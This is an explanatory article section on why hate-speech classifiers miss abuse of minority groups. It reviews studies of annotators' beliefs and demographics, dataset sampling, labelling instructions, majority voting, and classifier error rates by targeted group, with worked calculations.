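Race mattered much less than racist beliefs. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, a gap of 0.26 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. One can estimate from these figures that a person one standard deviation above average in racist beliefs would rate the posts about 0.44 points less offensive. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation between people in offensiveness ratings, while race accounts for about 1%, partly because only 13% of the sample was Black. Women gave higher ratings than men, by about a third of a standard deviation.

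The link between annotators' racist beliefs and their labels arises partly because the posts overlap with the scale used to measure those beliefs. One of the five posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to the denial that the scale measures, and people who agree with a post are unlikely to call it racist. The result is still relevant to missed hate, because people who share a prejudice also work as paid annotators. The correlation would probably be weaker for attacks that few people endorse, such as threats.

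The second survey was closer to ordinary dataset building. Sap and colleagues took 571 posts from existing hate-speech and toxicity datasets and had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rate each one. The 173 annotators answered a single question about each attitude instead of a full scale. Those with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, but the coefficients were only −0.13 and −0.19. These are not directly comparable with the correlations in the first survey, because single ratings are noisier than a person's average over five posts and one question measures a belief less precisely than a full scale. Sap and colleagues reported no significant association between ratings of the anti-Black posts and annotators' race or political leaning.

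They also reported, on much weaker evidence, that annotators with racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In the first survey, racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating posts in the dialect as racist, accounting for less than 1% of the variation, and no attitude predicted how offensive annotators found the posts. In the second survey, the association between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings just missed statistical significance. Political leaning was a better predictor there, with conservatives rating the posts as both more offensive and more racist. White and Black annotators did not differ in how offensive they found the dialect.

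Conservative and traditionalist participants also rated the posts with swear words as more offensive, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.25. An annotator pool dominated by such people would therefore tend to label swearing as toxic more often and politely worded racism less often. A classifier trained on those labels would miss implicit hate even if it reproduced them perfectly.

Sap and colleagues looked for this kind of pattern in the Perspective API by comparing its toxicity scores for the anti-Black posts in the second survey with annotators' ratings of racism. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators who scored above average on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored below. They concluded that the service seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as annotators with more racist beliefs do. However, the difference between the correlations was not quite significant (p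 = 0.056), and both are low. Like the AUC, a correlation also wouldn't change if the service scored every anti-Black post too low by the same amount.

Participants in both surveys gave their own opinions without a definition of toxicity. Many dataset builders give annotators detailed definitions, which may leave less room for personal beliefs, so the correlations in the table are probably larger than they would be in a dataset with strict instructions. Some builders have also deliberately chosen liberal annotators.

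### Stereotypes about the targeted group

Annotators may also judge abuse differently depending on how they see the group it targets. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, using a social psychology theory that stereotypes vary mainly in warmth (whether a group seems friendly) and competence (whether it seems capable).

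The researchers asked a diverse sample of Americans to rate a typical member of eight groups on an eight-point scale. Six were protected groups (women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, African Americans and gay people) and two were political (communists and liberals). The participants then used a short definition of hate speech to label 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. After the researchers removed people who failed checks of their understanding, 857 participants remained.

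Each extra point of competence that annotators attributed to a group was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group, while perceived warmth made no significant difference. The effect is small: an annotator who rated a group at the bottom of the competence scale and labelled three of the seven posts about it as hate speech would be expected to label 3.7 if they rated it at the top. Trained annotators had also disagreed on these posts, so stereotypes had more room to affect the labels than they would with obvious abuse.

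Among trained annotators, the pattern was reversed. The full Gab dataset has 27,665 posts, labelled by 18 research assistants who had studied a coding manual and passed a test. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes by how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence in ordinary English text. Posts about groups stereotyped as more competent were less likely to have a hate label. The assistants, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, may have been especially alert to attacks on groups that people look down on. Or Gab users may have written more hate about those groups. The two explanations are hard to separate because the dataset, unlike the first survey, did not have the same number of posts for every group.

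The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on the Gab labels, 100 times each, and compared their errors with the stereotypes. All three wrongly flagged more posts about groups stereotyped as cold and incompetent. Missed hate followed no consistent pattern. BERT and a simpler model based on word counts missed more hate about groups stereotyped as incompetent, while RoBERTa, a neural network similar to BERT, missed more about groups stereotyped as competent. In an earlier version, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), the team had tested only BERT and concluded that classifiers miss more hate against groups stereotyped as cold and incompetent. The results from the two added models do not support that conclusion.

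Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues divided the number of misses by all posts that mentioned a group, rather than by the hateful ones, so their published figures for missed hate are also not false negative rates in the usual sense. Suppose a classifier misses half of the hate against each of two groups, and each group is mentioned in 100 posts. If 10 posts about the first group are hateful and 60 about the second, the calculation gives 5% and 30%, although the false negative rate is 50% for both.

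### Separating lenient annotators from harmless posts

If one annotator calls 10% of posts hateful and another calls 30%, the first may be more lenient or may have received milder posts. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can help tell these explanations apart. Exam boards use it to avoid penalising a student whose essay went to a harsh marker.

Sachdeva and colleagues applied it to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains about 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter and labels from about 10,000 annotators. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, on matters such as disrespect, insult, dehumanisation and violence. For any two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model estimates the odds that an annotator picks the more hateful one:

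log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of answer k and pₖ₋₁ the probability of the answer one step below. θ is how hateful the comment is. δ reflects how extreme the question is, because a comment has to be more hateful to count as genocidal than as insulting. α is the annotator's reluctance to give high ratings. Sachdeva and colleagues call this severity, although a high value means the annotator is more lenient about hate. τₖ allows for some answers being rarer than others.

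If a comment has θ = 1, and δ and τₖ are 0, an annotator with α = 0 has odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, of choosing the higher answer, a probability of 73%. For an annotator with α = 1, the probability is 50%. The comment is equally hateful in both cases, but the second annotator is more likely than the first to choose the lower answer.

The model can estimate θ and α separately because annotators rate overlapping sets of comments. If one person consistently rates comments lower than others who saw them, that person's α goes up. If everyone gives a comment a low rating, its θ goes down. The method therefore cannot detect a blind spot that all annotators share. If none of them notices the insinuation in a comment, the model scores the comment as harmless.

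To see whether leniency depended on the target, Sachdeva and colleagues estimated α twice for each annotator, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. They could do this for 4,276 people. For the typical Black annotator, the odds of giving the more hateful of two answers were 1.42 times as high when the comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people. For the typical white annotator they were 0.97 times as high. If the chance of the higher answer were 50% for a comment about white people, it would be 59% for a comment about Black people with the Black annotator and 49% with the white one. (One sentence in the paper describes both groups as more lenient about attacks on their own group, but the results show the opposite.)

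Liberals, women, non-religious people and queer people were also relatively more sensitive to comments about Black people than conservatives, men, Christians and straight people were. Being Black correlated only weakly with these traits, so they were not simply proxies for race. But annotators varied widely within every group, and most showed no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of comment.

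A reanalysis of the same corpus also found only a small role for race. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, used 44,813 annotations of comments about people of colour. They converted each comment's wording into numbers and tested whether the same wording predicted different hate scores from white annotators than from annotators of colour. It did, but this explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the wording and the overall difference between the two groups. White annotators gave slightly higher scores on average, by less than 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the race variable, the opposite of what one would expect if white people overlooked abuse of other groups.

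In Ostrowicki and Plisiecki's main analysis, white annotators' scores depended more on openly violent vocabulary, and those of annotators of colour depended more on wording that needs context. That would help to explain why implicit hate goes unlabelled, but the word patterns changed a lot when they represented the wording with a different model. The overall result also depends on whether the score they were predicting, the corpus's continuous hate-speech score, is a single score per comment, like θ above. If it is, a difference by race would reflect only which comments annotators happened to receive, not how they judged them.

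### How well demographics predict labels

Group averages can differ even when most of the disagreement is within the groups. Dolan (2025), in *Is psychology getting race wrong?*, describes a study by the psychologist Joel Martinez that measured both. The 306 Black, Latino and white American participants rated how racist they found a series of anti-immigrant tweets. They rated every tweet several times so that Martinez could separate real differences of opinion from inconsistency.

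White participants gave lower ratings on average, but participants of the same race disagreed with one another as much as the whole sample did. A second study with 301 participants had the same result. Some of the disagreement was associated with political ideology and with symbolic racism, the belief that racial inequality comes from a lack of effort rather than from discrimination. Participants agreed most about aggressive language. These results fit those of Sap and colleagues, whose participants also differed more by belief than by race. They also fit the small average differences that Goyal and colleagues found between their pools of raters.

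In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) started instead with posts that had polarised labels, where ratings cluster around two or more separate points on the scale, and asked whether any group of annotators could account for the split. To score polarisation, they move outward from the most common rating, find the largest increase in annotators from one rating to the next, and divide it by the number who chose the most common rating. If 50% of annotators choose 1, none choose 2 or 3, 10% choose 4 and 40% choose 5, the largest increase is 30 points, from 4 to 5, and the score is 30/50, or 0.6. Ratings with one peak score 0.

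If differences between women and men caused the split, women's ratings should have a single peak, and so should men's. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also tested every possible group of at least three annotators. In two datasets with about five or six annotators per post, some posts remained polarised in every group, which they called inherent polarisation. It did not occur in two other datasets, which contain chatbot conversations with roughly 70 to 120 annotators each.

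The small number of annotators probably explains much of this. If five people rate a post 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, no three of them form a single cluster, so no grouping can pass the test. A larger sample might show two clear clusters. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also suspect this, although the chatbot conversations were less divisive too. They estimate that up to 20 annotators per post are enough to link polarisation to groups reliably, but most hate-speech datasets have far fewer.

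For known groups, ethnicity had a statistically significant link with polarisation in three of the four datasets (all but the second survey by Sap and colleagues), and gender had one in two. Most of the significant scores were below 0.2 in size, out of a maximum of 1. The highest, 0.53, was for transgender annotators, but it came from only 31 labels.

Demographics are even less useful for predicting one person's labels. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained large language models to predict how individual annotators would label texts. According to *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), the models did far better when given a person's earlier labels than when given that person's demographics. Annotators therefore seem to have fairly stable standards, but these are hard to predict from their race, age and gender. A dataset builder who recruits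 a few members of a targeted group may change the average label, but cannot assume that those few people will recognise the coded attacks that others miss.

### Recalling lived experience before labelling

Munir and colleagues suspected that annotators often have relevant experience but don't think about it while labelling. In a preliminary trial, they tested whether a reminder of that experience would change the labels. Each of 104 annotators rated ten short posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. Half the annotators had direct experience of their topic, for example as migrants or members of a religious minority.

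Before labelling, 60 of the annotators read about a public dispute, such as a town hall meeting over migrant housing. They then talked briefly with a language model about how the issue related to their own lives. The model turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 did the same labelling without this preparation.

| | Without preparation | With preparation |
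|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Rated "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Rated "not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.111 | 0.066 |

Munir and colleagues found that harm ratings rose and agreement fell with preparation. The increase in ratings was statistically significant when they compared each person's average (p = 0.029). They also read the reasons 24 participants gave for their ratings. About half of the reasons given with preparation referred to personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a type of rhetoric, compared with a fifth of those given without it. Some participants used their experience to argue that a post was harmless.

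The effect varied by topic. For posts about religion, the average rose from 2.53 without preparation to 3.33 with it. For posts about gender, it barely changed, from 2.94 to 2.88, but the ratings became more spread out. Each average comes from at most ten posts and only 12 people, so the differences between topics could easily be due to chance.

Recruiting people with direct experience did not by itself significantly change harm ratings (p = 0.61), although those people found the posts more relevant to their lives. With 52 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest difference. The recruitment categories were also so broad that a heterosexual woman counted as having direct experience of gender and sexuality, even if the post she was rating attacked gay men. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether gay men would have rated that post differently.

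Munir and colleagues selected the 30 artificial posts to look like ordinary opinion but mean something different to readers with experience of the group under attack. None contained slurs or threats. The trial is therefore relevant to implicit hate, but the researchers acknowledge that the effect would probably be smaller on a typical set of posts. Low agreement in both conditions is also to be expected, because the posts were chosen to divide people.

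Some participants may have rated posts as more harmful because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to (a demand effect). Those who had just discussed their experiences knew what the study was about, while the others had heard nothing about lived experience. Munir and colleagues argue that the fall in agreement counts against this explanation, since participants who were all trying to please the researchers should have agreed more. That isn't a strong argument, because agreement would also fall if only some of them were trying to. A better control group would have had an equally long conversation with the language model about an unrelated subject.

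## Studies of how sampling, instructions and vote counting shape the labels

Besides annotators' beliefs, a dataset depends on how its creators choose the posts, write the instructions and combine the votes. Each choice can hide abuse of a small group. The search for posts may miss the abuse, the instructions may define hate speech too narrowly to include it, or other annotators may outvote the few who recognise it.

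### Searching for hate speech

Because random samples contain so little hate speech, most dataset builders search for it. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and other abuse. Builders used keywords or hashtags to find posts for 73 of the datasets, collected posts sent to particular pages or accounts for 26, and collected posts written by particular users for 25. They combined several methods for 47 datasets.

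A keyword search finds only posts that contain the listed words, so a list of slurs would miss the post about the vanishing bicycles. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), which describes a hate-speech competition in English, German and Hindi, warns that handmade lists may limit a collection to the topics and words their makers remember. Someone who lists 40 slurs for Black people and gay men but only one for Roma will collect very little abuse of Roma, however common it is.

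Some groups receive far less attention from dataset builders than others. Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, reviewed 492 datasets and recorded which groups the builders named in their definitions or deliberately looked for. Race featured in 38% of the datasets, gender in 35% and religion in 32%, while class, disability and age were rare. Yu and colleagues also searched 15 widely used datasets for words associated with different groups. In some of them, up to 16% of the posts with an identifiable target concerned a kind of group that the builders had not planned for. Builders who don't know these posts are there can't check whether a classifier handles them well. The word search was rough, with a precision of 68% in a check of 33 posts, and it would have missed coded abuse.

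Searching for topics probably brings in more implicit abuse than searching for slurs. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets by the share of abusive posts that contained a word from a list of abusive terms. The share was 65 to 77% in the three datasets whose builders had started from a random sample and added more abuse, and 33 to 51% in the three whose builders had searched for topics that tend to attract abuse. The datasets came from different platforms, which could explain part of the gap. The implicit abuse that a topic search finds, however, is all about the topics the builder chose.

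The best-known example is a collection of about 16,000 tweets, labelled for racism and sexism, that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Many of the sexist tweets complained about women as football commentators, so "football", "commentator" and "announcer" became some of the strongest predictors of abuse in the collection. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. A classifier like this can appear to detect implicit sexism when it has learned to detect a topic, and it would be unlikely to flag a sexist remark about women surgeons.

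In the same collection, two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account, "Vile Islam", wrote 99% of the racist tweets (1,915). The next most prolific author of racist tweets wrote eight. Models trained on the collection therefore learned about racism almost entirely from one person, who, judging by the account's name, was mainly hostile to Muslims. They could do well on test tweets by the same person and still miss most abuse of Black or Asian people.

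Wiegand and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 80.5 on held-out tweets from this collection, but between 53 and 62 on the other five datasets. A score on held-out posts from the same collection is therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere. F1 also depends on false alarms, so these figures don't show how much more abuse the classifier missed on the other datasets.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers' performance on academic datasets with their performance on a random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, was 40% on the academic datasets but 9.4% on the random sample. Part of this drop was inevitable, since average precision falls when hate is rarer. The paper also compared the groups that researchers had studied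 in each language or country with the groups that people there actually attacked. Classifiers did better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), whereas the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. With only 12 languages and countries, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that more data doesn't help much if the data are about the wrong groups.

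### Borrowing a method from search engines

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, proposed a way to find hate speech without a word list. They adapted a method from search engine evaluation, where relevant documents are also rare and nobody can read the whole collection. Evaluators search the collection with many different engines, pool the documents that the engines rank highest, and judge only those.

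Rahman and colleagues did the same with classifiers. They trained five kinds of model on each of five existing datasets and ran the resulting 25 classifiers on a large random sample of tweets. They pooled every tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold, then drew from the pool at random because the top-scoring tweets were too alike. Crowd workers labelled 4,999 tweets in the final round, and about 14% of the tweets that passed a consistency check were hateful.

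The method found somewhat more hate speech without known hate words. Such tweets made up 12.7% of the hateful tweets in the new dataset, compared with 9.4% in the best earlier one. (Rahman and colleagues give 14.6% and 10.4% because they divide by the number of hateful tweets that do contain a hate word.) Some of the gain may have nothing to do with minorities. The paper's two printed examples of such tweets mock Republicans and liberals, groups that most definitions of hate speech don't cover.

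BERT trained on part of the new dataset missed 45% of the hateful test tweets that contained a hate word and 73% of those that didn't. The second figure comes from only 15 tweets, of which BERT missed 11.

Pooling can also miss kinds of hate speech that the older datasets don't cover. If none of the 25 classifiers has learned to recognise a coded attack on disabled people, it gets into the pool only by chance. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest active learning as an alternative. Annotators label a few starting examples, a model learns from them and picks the next posts to label, and the cycle repeats. In a trial, this found about 80% of the hateful tweets after half the labelling. But the trial used only tweets that pooling had already selected, so it didn't test whether active learning would find hate that pooling had missed.

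### Asking for an opinion or giving a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of instructing annotators. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own view, as in an opinion survey, and researchers need these to study how opinions differ. A company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive instructions, which require annotators to apply a written rule even if they disagree with it. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset builders had chosen neither approach, so their labels measured opinion badly and followed no consistent rule.

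They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table gives their average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
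| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines made a very large difference, but the short definition made none. Annotators who get only a one-sentence definition apparently fall back on their own opinions, so any prejudices and stereotypes behind those opinions can affect the labels even when a dataset has an official definition.

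Detailed instructions don't always produce agreement, though. Rahman and colleagues defined their terms and split the judgement into smaller questions about the language and the target, yet their crowd workers reached a kappa of only 0.16. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) recommends fixed rules for most datasets, because most exist to train yes-or-no classifiers. It notes, however, that even experts in criminal law disagree about some cases.

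Annotators can agree closely and still miss hate speech. If a rule doesn't mention a coded phrase, 20 careful annotators may all label it harmless, giving a perfect agreement score. Descriptive instructions at least let the annotators who know the phrase label it hateful. A written rule has the advantage that outsiders can read it and object to what it leaves out, but Röttger and colleagues warn that writing one can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it.

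### Definitions that leave groups out

Some labelling rules exclude whole groups. According to Yin and Zubiaga, the guidelines for HatEval, a widely used Twitter dataset, explicitly exclude hate against anyone other than women or immigrants. An attack on gay men would therefore be labelled as not hateful. A classifier trained on these labels learns to miss such attacks, and is scored as correct when tested on them. Waseem and Hovy's labels cover only racism and sexism, which leaves out hate against disabled people, for example. *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* (Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) describes defining hate speech as a political task because the definition determines who gets protection.

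Fortuna and colleagues also criticise the habit of grouping hate speech under toxicity or offensive language. Ordinary insults are much more common than hate speech, so a model trained on the broader category mostly learns to detect insults and does worse on hate speech.

In an invented test set, a classifier catches 80 of 100 attacks on women, 10 of 50 attacks on disabled people, and 800 of 850 insults that target no group. If the definition of hate speech covers only attacks on women, the miss rate is 20%. If it also covers attacks on disabled people, the rate is 40%. If the test counts everything toxic, the rate is 11%. The classifier's decisions are the same in all three cases, and it misses 80% of the attacks on disabled people.

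### Counting the votes

Most dataset builders reduce several annotators' opinions to one label. In Wang and colleagues' review, 48 of the 135 datasets used a simple majority, 27 brought in extra annotators to settle disputes, and nine discarded disputed posts. For more than half (78), the builders gave no information about who the annotators were, so users of those datasets can't tell whether anyone from a targeted group was among them.

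A majority vote can turn a small group's clear view into a rare label. Suppose that 10% of annotators belong to the group that a post attacks. Of these, 80% would call the post hateful, compared with 30% of everyone else. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator calls it hateful is

p = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35

A panel of five labels the post hateful if three, four or five of them say so:

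P(majority) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.24

The post gets a hateful label about 24% of the time, but that chance depends on how many of the five annotators happen to belong to the targeted group. If all five did, p would be 0.8 and the post would get the label about 94% of the time.

| Group members on a panel of five | Chance of a hateful label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 49% |
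| 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 94% |

With random recruitment, 59% of panels have no member of the group. Recruiting one member for every panel helps, but the post would still usually get a harmless label. Adding more annotators from the same pool to each panel makes a hateful label less likely, because a larger panel reflects the pool's majority more reliably. With 25 annotators, the chance falls to about 6%.

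Throwing out disputed posts doesn't solve the problem. A panel of five would disagree about this post 88% of the time, so the dataset would usually exclude it. When the panel did agree, it would nearly always agree that the post was harmless. A builder could instead count a post as hateful if at least two of the five say so, which raises this post's chance of being labeled hateful to 57%. That rule also produces more false labels. A post that only 10% of annotators find hateful would get the label 8% of the time, up from 1%.

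The 80% and 30% in this example are much further apart than the average differences that surveys have found. If the odds of a group member calling the post hateful were only 1.4 times those of an outsider, a mixed panel would label it hateful about 17% of the time and a panel of group members about 28%. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on annotation, argues that majority voting typically imposes a Western, white, male perspective. This is too strong a claim about hate-speech labels in general, given how much people within each group disagree. A gap as large as the example's is more plausible for particular posts, such as those using a code that few outsiders know, which are also the hardest for classifiers.

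### Testing a classifier on the majority's labels

Test labels usually come from the same kind of vote as training labels, so missed hate can go uncounted in a test, and the worse of two classifiers can even score higher. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 open attacks that everyone recognises, 200 coded posts like the one in the voting example, and many harmless posts. Two classifiers each catch 900 of the open attacks and flag none of the harmless posts. The first misses all the coded posts, and the second flags all of them.

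Panels of five from the general pool would call about 47 of the coded posts hateful, and panels from the targeted group would call about 188 hateful.

| | Lets coded posts through | Flags coded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, by the general pool's labels | 147 | 253 |
| Mistakes, by the targeted group's labels | 288 | 112 |

The first classifier misses only 14% of hateful posts and makes far fewer mistakes than the second when both are scored against the general pool's labels. A company that relied on this test would choose the first classifier, although it catches none of the coded abuse. When scored against the targeted group's labels, it misses 24% of hateful posts and is clearly the worse choice.

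Classifiers also score lower when researchers stop treating the combined label as the truth. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how consistently each annotator labels similar material, to separate stable opinions from carelessness and indecision. They then compared a classifier's predictions with each person's stable opinions instead of the combined label. On a comment toxicity task, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. No classifier could reach 1 on this measure, because a single prediction can't match the opinions of people who disagree. The figure also covers all annotators, so it doesn't show whether the classifier served targeted groups worse than others.

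Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found a similar problem in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A BERT model trained on the majority labels correctly classified 80% of the test posts on which the workers agreed and 58% of those on which they disagreed. Its overall accuracy of 69% hides this gap. Training the model on the share of votes each label received, instead of the majority label, made no significant difference.

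Some of the gap is expected, because a two-to-one vote could easily have gone the other way with different workers. Muhumuza and colleagues can show that the model does badly on disputed posts, but they can't show that workers from minorities were outvoted, because HateXplain doesn't record workers' backgrounds.

### Whether the targeted group's labels are right

Members of a targeted group can also be mistaken. If the post in the voting example were harmless, a panel from the group would wrongly call it hateful 94% of the time. The calculation shows whose view is outvoted, but deciding whether that view was correct requires other evidence. Röttger and colleagues point out that disagreement under descriptive instructions may come from a real difference in belief or from an error, and the labels alone don't show which.

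Muhumuza and colleagues took HateXplain posts on which the votes were split between "hateful" and "offensive", and looked for errors by comparing the words that annotators had highlighted as reasons for their labels. In 58% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped by more than half, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that many annotators read the post in the same way but disagreed about when offensive language becomes hateful. The comparison didn't cover the 57% of disputed test posts that at least one annotator had labelled "normal". These posts matter more for missed hate, because an annotator who doesn't recognise a coded insult would probably choose "normal".

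Annotators may disagree because they know different things or because they apply different standards. If a Jewish annotator recognises an antisemitic code that the others missed, they can check what it means and may change their labels. The minority label is then better because evidence supports it. If everyone understands the post but some find it more hurtful, nobody has made a factual mistake, and someone has to decide whose standard the classifier should follow. A written rule can settle this for one platform, although people may reasonably object to it.

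Members of a targeted group often disagree, so giving the group the only vote would also raise the question of who speaks for it. Muhumuza and colleagues, who favour recruiting from targeted communities, warn against assuming that any member can represent their community. They add that the work repeatedly exposes people to abuse of their own group, so it should be voluntary and properly paid, with mental-health support.

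Researchers can report a classifier's miss rate under each group's labels, as Binns and colleagues did for women and men, instead of treating one group's labels as the truth. Annotators can then explain their labels on the posts where the groups disagree. Their reasons would help show whether the classifier missed a coded attack or the annotators only differed over what is offensive.

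## Error rates on collected and generated posts, by targeted group

Researchers have calculated error rates for each targeted group on posts from social media and, more recently, on posts that language models wrote for testing. The rates usually differ a lot between groups, and the group that classifiers protect worst varies by study. It was Black women in a 2021 study, straight people in a 2026 test of Meta's Llama Guard 3, and women in a 2026 comparison of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

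### Accuracy on 15 groups in 2021

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021) believed their paper, *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, was the first to report results by targeted group. They trained BERT on *Learning from the Worst*, a dataset of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier. The model was 78% accurate overall. They also measured its accuracy on 15 groups, eight of which are in the table.

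| Targeted group | Training posts | Word overlap | Accuracy | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian people | 274 | 0.51 | 86% | 82% |
| Jews | 891 | 0.70 | 83% | 85% |
| Black people | 1,580 | 0.79 | 81% | 83% |
| Women | 1,652 | 0.65 | 73% | 71% |
| Immigrants | 545 | 0.58 | 66% | 69% |
| Hispanic people | 57 | 0.15 | 60% | 56% |
| Gay men | 217 | 0.43 | 43% | 57% |
| Black women | 144 | 0.45 | 41% | 59% |

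Accuracy was 41% for Black women, 37 percentage points below the overall figure, and for immigrants it was 12 points below. Accuracy is the share of all posts that a classifier gets right, so these gaps can reflect false alarms as well as missed hate. If every test post about Black women was hateful, the classifier missed 59% of them, but Shah and colleagues don't say whether every post was. They included any group with at least 25 test posts, and with only 25, the margin of error on 41% would be about 19 points either way.

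They blamed a shortage of training posts and differences in wording. To measure the differences in wording, they checked how many of the most common words in posts about a group were also common in the rest of the data. Accuracy on posts about Black people rose as they added more such posts to the training data. But across the 15 groups, accuracy correlates at only about 0.36 with the number of training posts and 0.50 with word overlap, which is weak evidence with so few groups. The training data had a sixth as many posts about South Asian people as about women, yet the classifier was much more accurate on posts about South Asian people. The 1,652 training posts about women and 1,580 about Black people evidently did little to improve accuracy on posts about Black women.

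Shah and colleagues' proposed fix is to label each word in context. The model compares its internal representation of a word with its representations of the label names, picks the closest label, and adds that label's representation to the word's before classifying the post. The word "gay" can then be labeled hateful in an insult and harmless in "my gay brother". They also trained the model to make the most common word-level label match the label of the whole post.

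Accuracy rose for ten groups, with the largest gains for Black women and gay men. It fell for four, including Hispanic people, for whom it was already among the lowest, and overall accuracy fell by one point. The results again include only accuracy, so it's unclear whether the repaired model caught more abuse of Black women or raised fewer false alarms.

### Training on one group and testing on another

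Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, tested whether a classifier trained to detect hate against one group can detect hate against another. They built a collection of English posts for each of ten groups, drawing equally on four existing datasets so that differences between datasets would not be mistaken for differences between groups. They then trained DistilBERT on each collection and tested it on all ten. F1 was often above 70 on the group the classifier was trained on and often below 40 on other groups.

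Classifiers transferred better within a category, such as race or religion, than between categories. They did worst when trained on hate about race or religion and tested on hate about gender or sexuality. Race and religion were closer to each other, perhaps because hateful posts often treat Muslims and Arabs as one group and attack Jews on both grounds.

Yoder and colleagues found little sign in the wording that hate speech against dominant groups (white people, men and Christians) is a different kind of speech from hate speech against marginalised groups. Some theorists argue that it is different because dominant groups have no history of violence against them. Classifiers trained on hate against one kind of group detected hate against the other fairly well. Removing hate against dominant groups from the training data improved results on two of seven datasets, but removing hate against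 a comparable set of other groups also improved results on two.

Differences in vocabulary help explain the poor transfer. "Terrorist" and "bomb" were among the most distinctive words in hate against Muslims and Arabs, "oven" and "gas" in hate against Jews, and "bathroom" in hate against LGBTQ people. A classifier trained mostly on anti-Black posts has few examples from which to learn that a remark about ovens can refer to the Holocaust.

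Training on many groups at once seems to help. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write posts about 34 groups in the voices of different characters, and built a training set of 67,452 posts with nearly equal numbers for each group. On 12 groups that a small Qwen model handled badly, training on about 2,000 posts about the group being tested raised average F1 from 28.1 to 55.6, and training on the full set raised it to 79.9.

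The full set was more than 30 times larger, though, so its size may explain much of the gain. In a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained another model on 10,000 posts about either five groups or all 34. F1 was higher with all 34 groups, by 2.3 points according to their table but 6.7 according to their text.

### Why classifiers miss implicit hate

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which contains no hostile words but implies that women are less qualified. To see why such a post gets through, suppose a simple word-based classifier has a constant of −3 and a weight of 5 for a certain slur. "Women" has a weight of 1 because hateful training posts often mention women, and every other word in the example has a weight of 0.

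- The post about hiring scores σ(−3 + 1) = 0.12.
- A post with the slur and the word "women" scores σ(−3 + 5 + 1) = 0.95.
- A harmless post that mentions women also scores σ(−3 + 1) = 0.12.

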